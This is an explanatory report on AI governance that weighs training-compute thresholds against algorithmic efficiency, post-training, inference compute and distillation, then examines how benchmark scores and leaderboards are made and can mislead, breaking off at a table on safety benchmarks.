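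Heim and Koessler begin by arguing that training compute correlates with risk. More compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, as the scaling laws describe. Models with lower error tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm if someone misuses them or if they fail while many people depend on them. Heim and Koessler accept that each of these relationships is imperfect and call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk.

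Meta's work on Llama is decent evidence that compute and capability are linked. Its researchers trained small models on up to 10^22 FLOP and used them, together with the older Llama 2 models, to predict how the 405B model would score on a test of science questions. The prediction was only slightly too low, even though the final run used thousands of times more compute than the small ones. However, Meta was predicting the results of its own training method on its own data, which is easier than inferring from compute alone how models from two different companies will compare.

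Some abilities also appear abruptly, which Pistillo and colleagues treat as a reason to look closely at large training runs. Early, smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems, and performance rose well above chance only at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to scoring rules that give no credit for nearly correct answers. Pistillo and colleagues reply that in practice an answer often has to be exactly correct.

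Regulators can also learn a model's training compute early. The Llama researchers set a budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP before they knew the model's exact size. For that budget, a scaling law suggested 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, close to what Meta went on to train. Companies have to plan this way because large runs are so expensive. A statute can therefore require protection against theft during training, which it could not do if it had to wait for test results. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) lists expected compute among the facts that companies could report to governments before a run starts.

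Compute is a single quantity that developers can easily calculate from records they already keep. Heim and Koessler add that it is hard to game. A developer could train a model to do badly on a particular benchmark without making it much less useful, but with a given training method, cutting compute makes the model worse. They acknowledge that better methods lower the compute needed for any given ability, but treat this as ordinary progress that regulators can answer by updating the threshold. One weakness of the measure is that, according to Pistillo and colleagues, there is no agreed way to count compute. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1%, but that reason has weakened as reinforcement learning has grown.

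Outsiders can, at least in principle, check how much compute a developer used without access to the model or its training data, because a cloud provider knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware, so companies such as Microsoft and Amazon could confirm how much they used. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory mostly use chips belonging to their parent companies, so there may be no independent provider to ask. Finding a training run that a developer never declared is harder still.

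Finally, a compute threshold spares small developers, because few universities or start-ups can spend enough on one model to reach it. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips costs about $7 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for one of 10^26, assuming a price of $1.80 per chip-hour, which they considered rather optimistic. Actual runs can cost more. At the same price, the chip-hours listed for Llama 3.1 405B would cost about $56 million, roughly twice what their figures imply for a run of that size. But a fixed threshold gradually reaches smaller companies as compute gets cheaper. Epoch AI finds that the performance a dollar buys has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023.

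Both papers propose compute as a filter for deciding which models get a closer look. Compute does not measure danger, and neither paper presents it as doing so. When a model crosses the threshold, its developer notifies the regulator, tests the model and assesses its risks. The test results then determine which safeguards the developer must adopt. Heim and Koessler would let a few precautions, such as security during training, depend directly on compute, provided that developers can drop them if they prove unnecessary.

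This design follows the principle that cruder proxies should trigger lighter and less final duties. Other fields regulate in the same way. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it carries out a full ecological risk assessment. The EU requires online platforms to assess their risks to society once they have 45 million monthly users, although reaching that number does not itself make a platform harmful. Heim and Koessler also want most AI rules to ignore compute, because a small hiring program can discriminate as easily as a large one and a model of any size can infringe copyright.

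Even the Frontier Model Forum, whose members would have to comply with the rules, accepts training compute as a useful trigger for closer evaluation until more direct measures of capability are ready.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, the campaigners Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a worldwide "pause button" that would prevent anyone from training a model above a set amount of compute. Chips would carry built-in limits, an international registry would track them, and governments could cap their production. The campaigners argue that tests for dangerous abilities miss failures that nobody has foreseen. They consider compute only an indirect proxy for risk, but argue that limiting it lets governments step in before uncontrollable abilities might emerge.

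Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban models based on their training compute. This ties the heaviest possible restriction to a very crude proxy, which the filter design is meant to avoid. Whether the ban is reasonable depends mostly on how much harm one expects the worst models to do. If a single undetected one could be catastrophic, banning many harmless models might be justified. But the proposal would still rely on capability tests to decide when to lower the limit as training methods improve, so some of the weaknesses of testing would remain.

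### What compute made visible

Measuring compute showed how few companies could train the largest models. Epoch AI estimates how much compute five leading American developers had at the end of 2025, measured in equivalent H100 chips. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The ranges are wide, and DeepMind could have had anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. One million H100s would be enough for dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4. The totals also include compute used to answer users' questions, which was about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. Epoch AI thinks that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to users other than these five companies.

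Training compute requires chips, buildings and electricity, which governments already know how to inspect and tax, whereas a parameter count only describes a file. Thinking in terms of compute therefore drew policymakers' attention to the supply chain. Al Ramiah and colleagues list places where a state could intervene, including chip factories, exports and cloud companies' identity checks on their customers. A government can intervene at most of these points without wanting a pause in AI development, since it might only want to know who can train a very large model.

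Compute also gives some warning of models that don't exist yet. At fivefold growth a year, the largest training runs become ten times larger in about 17 months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) uses trends of this kind to forecast how many models will exceed the legal compute thresholds by 2028. Data centre construction is more concrete evidence of future compute. According to Epoch AI, a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, and Meta's Hyperion site should have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, more than twice the capacity of the largest known site today.

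The warning depends on the trend continuing, and part of the trend may soon end. Training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, which accounts for roughly a third of the growth in compute since 2018. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer would do better to start later with improved chips and methods. On current trends, the longest runs will reach that limit around 2027. Developers would then have to add chips faster to keep compute growing at the same rate.

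## What training compute leaves out

Two developers can get very different results from the same training compute, and either can later improve its model with little extra compute or let it work longer on each task. Researchers have tried to measure these effects separately, and found that several are as large as the tenfold gap between the European and American legal thresholds.

### Algorithmic efficiency

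Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. It improves when someone finds a better model design, training procedure or training text. Researchers often multiply the FLOP count by the gain in efficiency since some starting date and call the result effective compute. If a developer doubles its training compute in a year while its methods become three times as efficient, effective compute grows sixfold but the FLOP count only doubles.

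The best-known estimate comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, who studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their finding that the pre-training compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, efficiency improves 2.7-fold each year. The compute needed for image recognition had fallen at almost the same pace, halving every nine months.

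Newer estimates are mostly higher. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 paper, reviewed the evidence in February 2026 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess was about tenfold a year, including post-training, with an 80% range from twofold to 50-fold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute that favours strict limits on AI, bases its figure on the models that set a new low for the compute needed to reach each score. It fits a line through those models for each score, then averages the slopes using subjective weights.

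Lines like these often rest on a handful of models, so they can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Taken literally, this is a fivefold gain in a month, which would compound to about 240-million-fold in a year. The statistical models have a different weakness, because they tend to assume that every company's methods are equally good at any given time. One critic, Parker Whitfill, calculated that this assumption could make one of Ho's estimates as much as nine times too fast. But a simpler comparison also points to rapid progress. OpenAI's small 2025 model, gpt-oss-20b, does much better on MMLU than GPT-3 did, with about the same training compute. Epoch AI uses such comparisons to estimate a gain of two to five times a year.

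A fixed legal threshold therefore drifts. Suppose that some dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP today, and that the compute needed for it halves every *h* months. After *t* months it takes:

10^26 × 2^(−t/h) FLOP

At a halving time of 8.4 months, the compute needed to reach a given ability falls to a tenth in 28 months. A developer could then match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP using only 10^25, and a rule that applied only above 10^26 would not cover the new model.

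| Yearly gain in efficiency | Halving time | Needed after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (low end of Ho's 2026 range) | 12 months | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 2.7-fold (2024 estimate) | 8.4 months | 3.7 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^24 |
| 10-fold (Ho's 2026 best guess) | 3.6 months | 10^25 | 10^24 | 10^23 |
| 50-fold (high end of his range) | 2.1 months | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 | 8 × 10^20 |

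The last figure in the table would cost about $1,000 in chip rental at the price Heim and Koessler assumed. That is hard to believe, so a 50-fold rate probably couldn't last three years for any one ability. But even at the best-guess rate, a threshold would be badly out of date within one legislative term.

The drift may also be slower for small developers than for large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), a paper led by Hans Gundlach, compares the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM, which reads text one token at a time. In its experiments, as Epoch AI describes them, the modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16, and its advantage kept growing with the size of the run. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers accounted for 72% of the measured gains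 at 2023 compute levels, on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest came from Chinchilla's better balance between model size and training text.

On this account, much of what looked like a stream of inventions was a few inventions that helped more as training runs grew. Gundlach's paper estimates a total gain of about 3,400-fold over a decade for the largest runs but perhaps only 20-fold at 10^16 FLOP, which is less than Moore's law would have given. Someone training on a few chips would then benefit little from progress at the frontier. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the results for large runs depend on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. The experiments also did not measure improvements in data, which the researcher Beren Millidge thinks are the main source of efficiency gains. Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered and artificial text aimed at the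 tasks they care about. A small developer may find it much easier to copy this change than to buy chips.

### Improving a finished model

A developer can make a model more capable after its expensive pre-training, for example by training it further or connecting it to software tools. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues estimated how much more training compute would have given the same benefit. A single technique was usually equivalent to using 5 to 30 times as much training compute, according to Epoch AI's table of estimates.

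These were rough estimates for particular tasks, and the gains from several techniques should not be multiplied together. But if even one technique improves performance on a task as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP that uses it will do the task as well as one trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP without it, while its recorded training compute will hardly change.

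The software around a model can have a large effect too. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether AI can handle unfamiliar problems. In August 2026 NVIDIA reported that its system for running AI agents had completed all 183 levels of the public version (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). Leading models score far lower in ordinary runs. Performance on public levels may not carry over to hidden ones, but a gap that large is unlikely to come only from differences in the models' training.

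A model may become more dangerous after its release. A developer might test it, find that it can't carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, and publish the weights. Six months later, someone else might give it better tools or a short round of extra training and find that it can. A regulator who watched only for large training runs would have had no reason to re-examine the model.

### Reinforcement learning and the GPT-5 reversal

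Reinforcement learning has changed the relationship between compute and capability more than most techniques have. Until about September 2024, developers typically used a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. They then learned to train "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, and found that more post-training made these models much better. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the new methods could cut the pre-training compute needed to reach a given level of performance about tenfold.

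In an example with round numbers, a developer using the old methods might spend $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With the new methods, the same $2 million of post-training could match that performance with only $20 million of pre-training, cutting the total from $202 million to $22 million. The tenfold figure is based on limited data and varies between benchmarks. It fits best in mathematics, science and code, where a computer can often check the answer and reward the model automatically.

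This probably explains an odd result in 2025. OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT. Continuing that trend with GPT-5 would have required about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the newsletter Transformer. But Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5 had a few months earlier, though OpenAI has not published either total. GPT-5 was nevertheless better at many useful tasks, including coding and search.

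OpenAI could have applied the same post-training to GPT-4.5, and might have gotten an even better model. Epoch AI thinks time was the main obstacle. Reinforcement learning takes many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. So OpenAI pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model.

OpenAI's estimated spending on computing for research and development, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Training compute per model fell that year, so tracking it model by model would have missed the growth in the company's overall use of compute.

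GPT-5 was an extreme case of a wider slowdown. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, even though the largest runs were growing fivefold a year. The largest runs often did not produce the best models. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, used more than three times GPT-4's compute but did not clearly outperform rival models.

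Epoch AI expected the reversal to be temporary. By one estimate, developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that starts at 1% of pre-training compute would match it in eight months, and developers could then no longer expand it cheaply. GPT-6 would therefore probably need more compute than GPT-4.5.

That forecast seems to have been right. Franzen reports that at the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's Aidan Clark called the model's training run the company's largest. OpenAI used more than 100,000 graphics chips for the pre-training, according to *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (吕, 2026), a report in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai. OpenAI hasn't said how long the chips ran, but 100,000 H100s working at 40% of their peak speed would pass 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days, and newer chips would be faster.

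Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP in training, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). That is less than a fifth of what Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, released in 2025.

### Compute at the time of use

Inference compute can make a model more capable without any change to its parameters. The model can write a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, or make many attempts at a problem and keep the best. In *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025) set out to explain why accuracy in experiments often rises by a fixed amount each time compute is multiplied by a fixed factor. If ten times the compute takes a model from 40% to 50% on a test, the next ten points need another tenfold increase, to a hundred times the original amount.

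Repeated attempts help most when it is easy to tell whether an answer is right. Suppose a model solves a hard task in 5% of attempts, that each attempt is independent, and that a program can recognise a success. The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

1 − 0.95^k

If a model solves a task on 5% of attempts and the attempts are independent, it has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 92% chance in fifty. The extra attempts are useful when the user can tell which one succeeded. An attacker trying to break into a computer system can see whether a method worked, but a user who asks for a legal strategy may be unable to pick out the one good draft from fifty. Real attempts also tend to fail for the same reasons, so the gain is usually smaller than these figures suggest.

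Running a model takes little compute compared with training it. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10^15 FLOP to write 10,000 tokens. Fifty attempts of that length take 10^17, a hundred-millionth of a training run of 10^25. Harder problems may need vastly more than fifty attempts, but a rule based on training compute ignores them all. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that neither the EU's threshold nor the American order of 2023 attached any duty to inference. Ansari suggests that an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that can think and retry at length. These figures are illustrative, and no experiment has established that hundredfold reduction for dangerous abilities.

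In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that if capability depends heavily on compute at the time of use, regulatory thresholds based on training compute will miss much of it. But stolen or published weights also become less useful to someone who can't afford to run the model for long. Ord separately discusses the compute developers use to run models inside the training process, because its effects are harder to predict and could include models that help train better successors.

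A danger that depends on heavy use of a model is at first limited to people with large budgets, but this may not last. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen five- to tenfold a year for frontier models. At that rate, an attack that requires $100,000 of computing this year would cost $10,000 to $20,000 next year. Competition and cheaper chips account for part of the fall, and better algorithms account for about a threefold drop each year.

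Regulators could watch inference directly. Ansari assesses twenty ways to monitor it, verify what providers report or enforce limits, and finds that fifteen rely on technology that commercial providers already use. That makes inference governance more practical than it may sound, at least where a cooperative company runs the model on its own servers. None of the twenty would be adequate against a capable state that runs a model itself. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes on users' privacy much more than counting the operations in a training run.

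*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could keep the option of restraining AI, suggests one reason for less concern. If dangerous abilities need a great deal of inference compute, perhaps only large computing clusters could supply it, and governments that monitor training would already be watching those clusters. This argument holds only while the abilities need that much compute.

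### Distillation and cheap copies

A distilled model, or "student", needs less training compute because it learns from a stronger "teacher" model instead of learning everything from raw text. An early example was DistilBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's performance with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI.

Training on a teacher model's output reduces the compute a student model needs, but the usual count of the student's training compute leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. For example, a developer might use a dense model the size of Llama 3.1 405B to write a trillion tokens of training text, then train a student with 8 billion parameters on them.

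| Stage | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | Meta's budget for the 405B model | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Writing the text | 2 × 405 billion × 1 trillion | 8.1 × 10^23 |
| Training the student | 6 × 8 billion × 1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^22 |

Even if a rule counted the compute used to generate synthetic data, the student's total would be under 9 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the EU's threshold. The student would exceed the threshold only if the rule also counted the compute used to train the teacher. Counting that compute for every student would be hard to justify, since one teacher may help to produce thousands of harmless students.

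Distillation mainly copies abilities that already exist. A developer that has never trained a model above 10^25 FLOP usually can't use distillation to surpass its own best model, because it has no better model of its own to learn from, but it can learn from a competitor's. Distillation therefore explains little about how the frontier advances. It is a good explanation of why other developers catch up so quickly, though Chinese companies have also closed part of the gap with their own research.

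Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concludes that frontier abilities are likely to become widely available without restrictions in less than a year, partly because people can run good open models on a personal computer. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight model of October 2026 was six to seven months behind the closed ones, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A compute threshold may therefore put the first model with a dangerous ability under supervision and still miss the widely available models that later match it. Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so someone who copies its weights can use it without paying to train it.

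### Specialised biology models

All the estimates so far concern general-purpose models. Training compute is an even worse guide when models learn from different kinds of data. A general language model uses compute to learn about everything people write about, from cookery to contract law. A biological sequence model trains on DNA, RNA or proteins and learns which sequences are likely to work in a living thing. Because it doesn't need that broader knowledge, it can be small and still be very good at its one subject. Training one with 10 billion parameters on a trillion letters of DNA would take about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of 10^26.

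The danger of a biological model depends on what the sequences it produces can do. A model that can improve a harmless virus for gene therapy might also help someone alter a dangerous one. The 2023 US executive order on AI set a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold.

The FLOP counts of a general chatbot and a specialised biology model don't show which poses the greater risk. The chatbot might be more useful to a beginner who doesn't know the laboratory methods, while the biology model might add more to what an expert can do. Most biology models have nothing to do with dangerous organisms, and a user would still need a laboratory and the skill to make and test what a model proposed.

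### Hooker's objection and the replies

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, so a threshold based on compute is likely to fail. As Ansari summarises the argument, more compute doesn't always bring more risk. Risk also depends heavily on how people use a model once it is trained. Hooker further objected that thresholds assume researchers can predict what a model can do at a given scale, which they mostly can't.

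Evidence since 2024 supports this argument. GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b used about the same training compute but have very different abilities, so the relationship between compute and capability is not stable over time. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 with less training compute, so more compute does not always produce a better model, even within one company. Neither comparison measures risk directly, but both weaken the case for thresholds, which depends on a link between compute and capability.

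Defenders of thresholds reply that a filter need not be precise. Heim and Koessler, and Pistillo and colleagues, wanted to use compute only to select models for closer testing. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer only has to do some paperwork and tests. This is a good answer to complaints about false alarms, such as a huge model that turns out to be mediocre, but a weaker answer to complaints about missed models, because a model below the threshold may never be tested. Better algorithms, post-training, inference and distillation all make models below the threshold more capable, so most errors are now missed models, which are more serious than false alarms. A regulator can compensate by setting the threshold low and accepting more false alarms.

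Legislators can also update the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the EU's AI Act allows this but has no automatic formula for it. How low the threshold has to start depends on how often they review it. If the compute needed for an ability falls tenfold a year, the threshold has to start at a tenth of the dangerous level to remain safe until an annual review, or at a hundredth if reviews are two years apart.

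It isn't obvious whether to raise or lower the threshold. Erben and colleagues, who defend the EU's approach, recommended raising its threshold to 10^26, while Barnett argues that a threshold must come down as algorithms improve. Growing budgets push more models over a fixed threshold each year, so raising it keeps the number under supervision manageable. But better algorithms make the models just below it more capable, and only a lower threshold would cover those. If algorithms keep improving, the threshold would eventually have to fall to what a single consumer graphics card can do, and Barnett accepts that governing AI through compute would then probably be infeasible.

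A third reply, which has some merit, is that the companies at the frontier tend to use the most compute, so a threshold will usually cover them. If the biggest improvements in efficiency help only in large training runs, a start-up with clever ideas and few chips is unlikely to overtake OpenAI. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes how University of Chicago researchers reviewed past advances and found that the most important ones took large amounts of compute to develop and test. Hooker's argument does not show that a developer can reach the general frontier with a tiny budget, and no one has done so.

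Compute is much better at identifying leading companies than leading models. OpenAI remained one of the world's largest users of compute throughout 2025, although its best new model took less compute to train than the one before. A threshold for each training run can miss such a model, but a threshold for a company's total research spending would not. Neither threshold would catch a small firm that distils a dangerous ability from someone else's model.

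## Benchmark scores and the indexes built from them

A benchmark score comes from testing the finished model, unlike training compute. It is usually the percentage of tasks the model got right.

### How a score is made

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into the ability it is supposed to measure, the task that stands in for that ability, and the grading rule. GSM8K is supposed to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its task is school word problems, and a program marks an answer right only if it matches the key exactly. With 29 expert reviewers, Bean and colleagues examined 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and tallied what their designers had chosen for each part.

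The designers wrote at least some new questions for 43% of the benchmarks, reused questions from older benchmarks, also for 43% (the groups overlap), and used language models to generate some for 31%. For about 12%, they relied entirely on datasets that were easy to get, which can skew the results. For example, AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. This makes a model's AIME score a poor guide to how well it calculates with awkward numbers.

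A benchmark's usefulness also depends on how much its questions vary in difficulty. The online essay *A benchmark is a sensor* gives the example of a test with 1,000 questions. If all of them are about equally hard, the test separates models near that level very well but is useless for the rest. If the difficulty varies widely, the test covers more models, but the results are noisy because there are few questions at each level.

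Whoever runs the test then chooses the prompt. GPT-3's MMLU score, for example, came from prompts that put five worked examples before each question. Scores are sensitive to small changes in wording, and giving a model a calculator or a way to run code can change its score a good deal. Testers also decide how many attempts to allow, and more attempts usually raise the score.

Benchmark grading is often mechanical. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81% used exact matching for at least part of the grading, and 17% used a language model as judge. But testers still have to decide how to score a refusal. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how Claude Fable 5's safety filters blocked some test questions in 2026. Testers could count a blocked question as a failure or retry it on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The testing company Artificial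 Analysis recorded such a fallback on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index. At that rate, the choice could change a percentage score by up to about eight points.

Even with these choices settled, a score is an estimate from a limited number of questions. A score of 90% on a 200-question test has a margin of error of about four points. Only 16% of the reviewed benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, so a new set of questions might reverse many published rankings.

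### From GLUE to FrontierMath

Researchers at New York University, the University of Washington and DeepMind released GLUE in April 2018. It averaged scores on nine language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive or whether one sentence follows from another. Early systems averaged about 70. In June 2019 XLNet reached 88.4, above the 87.1 scored by human volunteers and paid workers. By then much of the same team had released SuperGLUE, with eight harder tasks, on which people averaged 89.8. Microsoft's DeBERTa passed that mark in January 2021, although it was not built to write text. Reaching "human level" on these tests meant only that a model had matched people at a few narrow exercises.

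MMLU replaced language exercises with exam questions in 57 subjects. Lee reports later scores of 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023, 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. Companies then largely stopped reporting MMLU scores. GPQA, from November 2023, has harder multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts in the relevant field got about 65% right, and skilled people from other fields got about 34% even with web access. The best model at first scored 39%, and leading models passed 90% on the hardest subset about two years later.

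SWE-bench, released in October 2023, was a bigger departure. A model must change the code of an open-source Python project to fix a real reported problem, and the project's own tests check whether the change works. The best model at release fixed about 2% of the problems. In 2024 OpenAI had software developers screen the problems and published a checked set of 500. The top score on that set was 80.9% in March 2026, according to AgentWiki's *Benchmark leaderboard*.

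Two later tests were meant to last. Humanity's Last Exam, which MMLU's lead author Dan Hendrycks helped write, is a collection of expert questions in subjects from chemistry to law. FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems from Epoch AI, and the best models of November 2024 solved fewer than 2% of them. In August 2025 GPT-5 mini, a small version of GPT-5, solved 19%, according to Epoch AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated late that year that the hardest existing tests were still well beyond the best models. Nine months later, OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a score of 98% on Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest level.

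| Benchmark | Released | Best score at about that time | Later score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | April 2018 | about 70 | 88.4 (June 2019) | 14 months |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 71.5 | 90.3 (January 2021) | 20 months |
| MMLU | September 2020 | 43.9% | 90.2% (2025) | over 4 years |
| SWE-bench | October 2023 | 2% | 80.9% on the checked set (March 2026) | about 2.5 years |
| GPQA | November 2023 | 39% | over 90% on the hardest subset (late 2025) | 2 years |
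| FrontierMath | November 2024 | under 2% | 98% on Tier 4 (September 2026) | 22 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | 13.4% | 44.7% (April 2026) | 15 months |

Epoch AI finds that benchmarks usually saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score too high for the test to separate them. A very low starting score doesn't guarantee that a benchmark will last, since models started far lower on FrontierMath than on MMLU, yet FrontierMath saturated in less than half the time. Ho and colleagues had warned that their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests, because too few models have done well on them to show how fast scores rise.

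### How scores mislead

A test can stop separating the leading models well before they approach 100%. In AgentWiki's list from March 2026, the top six models on SWE-bench came from five companies and scored between 77.8% and 80.9%. With 500 problems, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 3.5 points. Comparing models on the same problems is somewhat more precise than that, but the order of the six still meant little. Anyone choosing between them would have learned more by comparing prices or trying the models on their own code.

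MMLU is the standard example of saturation. Since 2024 the best models have all scored between 88% and 93%. Lee suggests that such differences could be random noise, but that explains only part of them. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, so chance in the choice of questions accounts for about half a point either way. Differences in prompts and errors in the test more likely explain the rest.

About 6.5% of MMLU questions contain errors, such as a wrong answer in the key, so a model that always gave the correct answer would score little more than 93%. GPT-4.1 fell 9.8 points short of a perfect score in 2025, and errors in the test could account for up to two thirds of that gap. A score close to 100% would be suspicious, because a model could reliably match the wrong answers only if it had seen them. Mistakes of this kind may be common. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report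 that Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks that autumn, approved one, graded three as flawed, and could not get enough information to judge the other four.

Public leaderboards add another problem, because companies may choose which results to publish. Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023, shows a user two anonymous answers to the same prompt and asks which is better. It turns millions of votes into ratings with a method also used for games. If model A has rating R_A and model B has rating R_B, the chance that a user prefers A is approximately:

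1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of their contests. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied two million such contests and found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions ahead of its Llama 4 release, and Google tested 10 in the first quarter of 2025. The paper found no private tests by academic laboratories.

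A rating based on a few thousand votes is partly luck, so a company that enters 20 models and keeps only the top score has an advantage over one that enters a single model. Singh and colleagues demonstrated the role of luck by entering the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They then entered two slightly different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The likely size of the advantage is less certain. In one part of their paper, Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, but in another they report a gain of about 50 points from testing 20.

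Most of the team worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard and had complained about its treatment there. The team discloses this, and the experiment with identical models is hard to dismiss regardless of who ran it.

Companies on the leaderboard also collect the users' prompts, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received about 20% of all the data and Google 19%, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. To test the data's effect, they trained versions of a model on different amounts of it, keeping the total amount of training fixed. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. It did little for performance on other tasks, so the ArenaHard result alone would overstate the model's improvement.

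This is a mild form of contamination, which means test material getting into the training data. In more serious cases, the questions themselves get in. GSM8K's problems have been public since 2021, and Bean and colleagues cite research in which models did significantly worse on a newly written set of similar problems. Contamination can happen without developers intending to cheat, because popular tests get copied all over the web and the fixes for SWE-bench's problems are in the public history of each project. Researchers also keep the training methods that raise scores on well-known tests, so over the years their methods come to suit those tests.

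The hardest problem to fix is that a test may measure something other than what its name suggests. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 78% defined the ability they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% came with any evidence that the test measured what it claimed to, and fewer than 10% used complete tasks from real life. About a fifth required answers in a strict format, such as computer-readable lists, so a model could fail a reasoning question by misplacing a bracket. These counts depend on judgement, and two reviewers who assessed the same papers agreed only moderately. The review also left out tests that companies published without going through a conference. Still, a lawmaker who reads that a model scores 90% "in reasoning" can reasonably ask what the questions were.

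### When a safety score measures ability

A wrong label on a benchmark matters most when the label is "safe". In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated whether common safety benchmarks measure anything separate from general ability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ability tests, including MMLU and GSM8K, and rescaled each test to the same average and spread so that none would dominate. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most.

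A single combination of scores captured 71% of the variation between chat models, much more than it would if abilities were unrelated. Models that were good at school mathematics were generally also good at medical questions and common sense. Ren and colleagues called this combination a model's capabilities score. They ranked the models by that score and by each safety benchmark, then calculated how closely the two orders matched. A correlation of 100% means the orders are the same, zero means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means more capable models tend to do worse on the safety benchmark. A higher safety score always means a safer model.

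| Benchmark | What it is supposed to measure | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|
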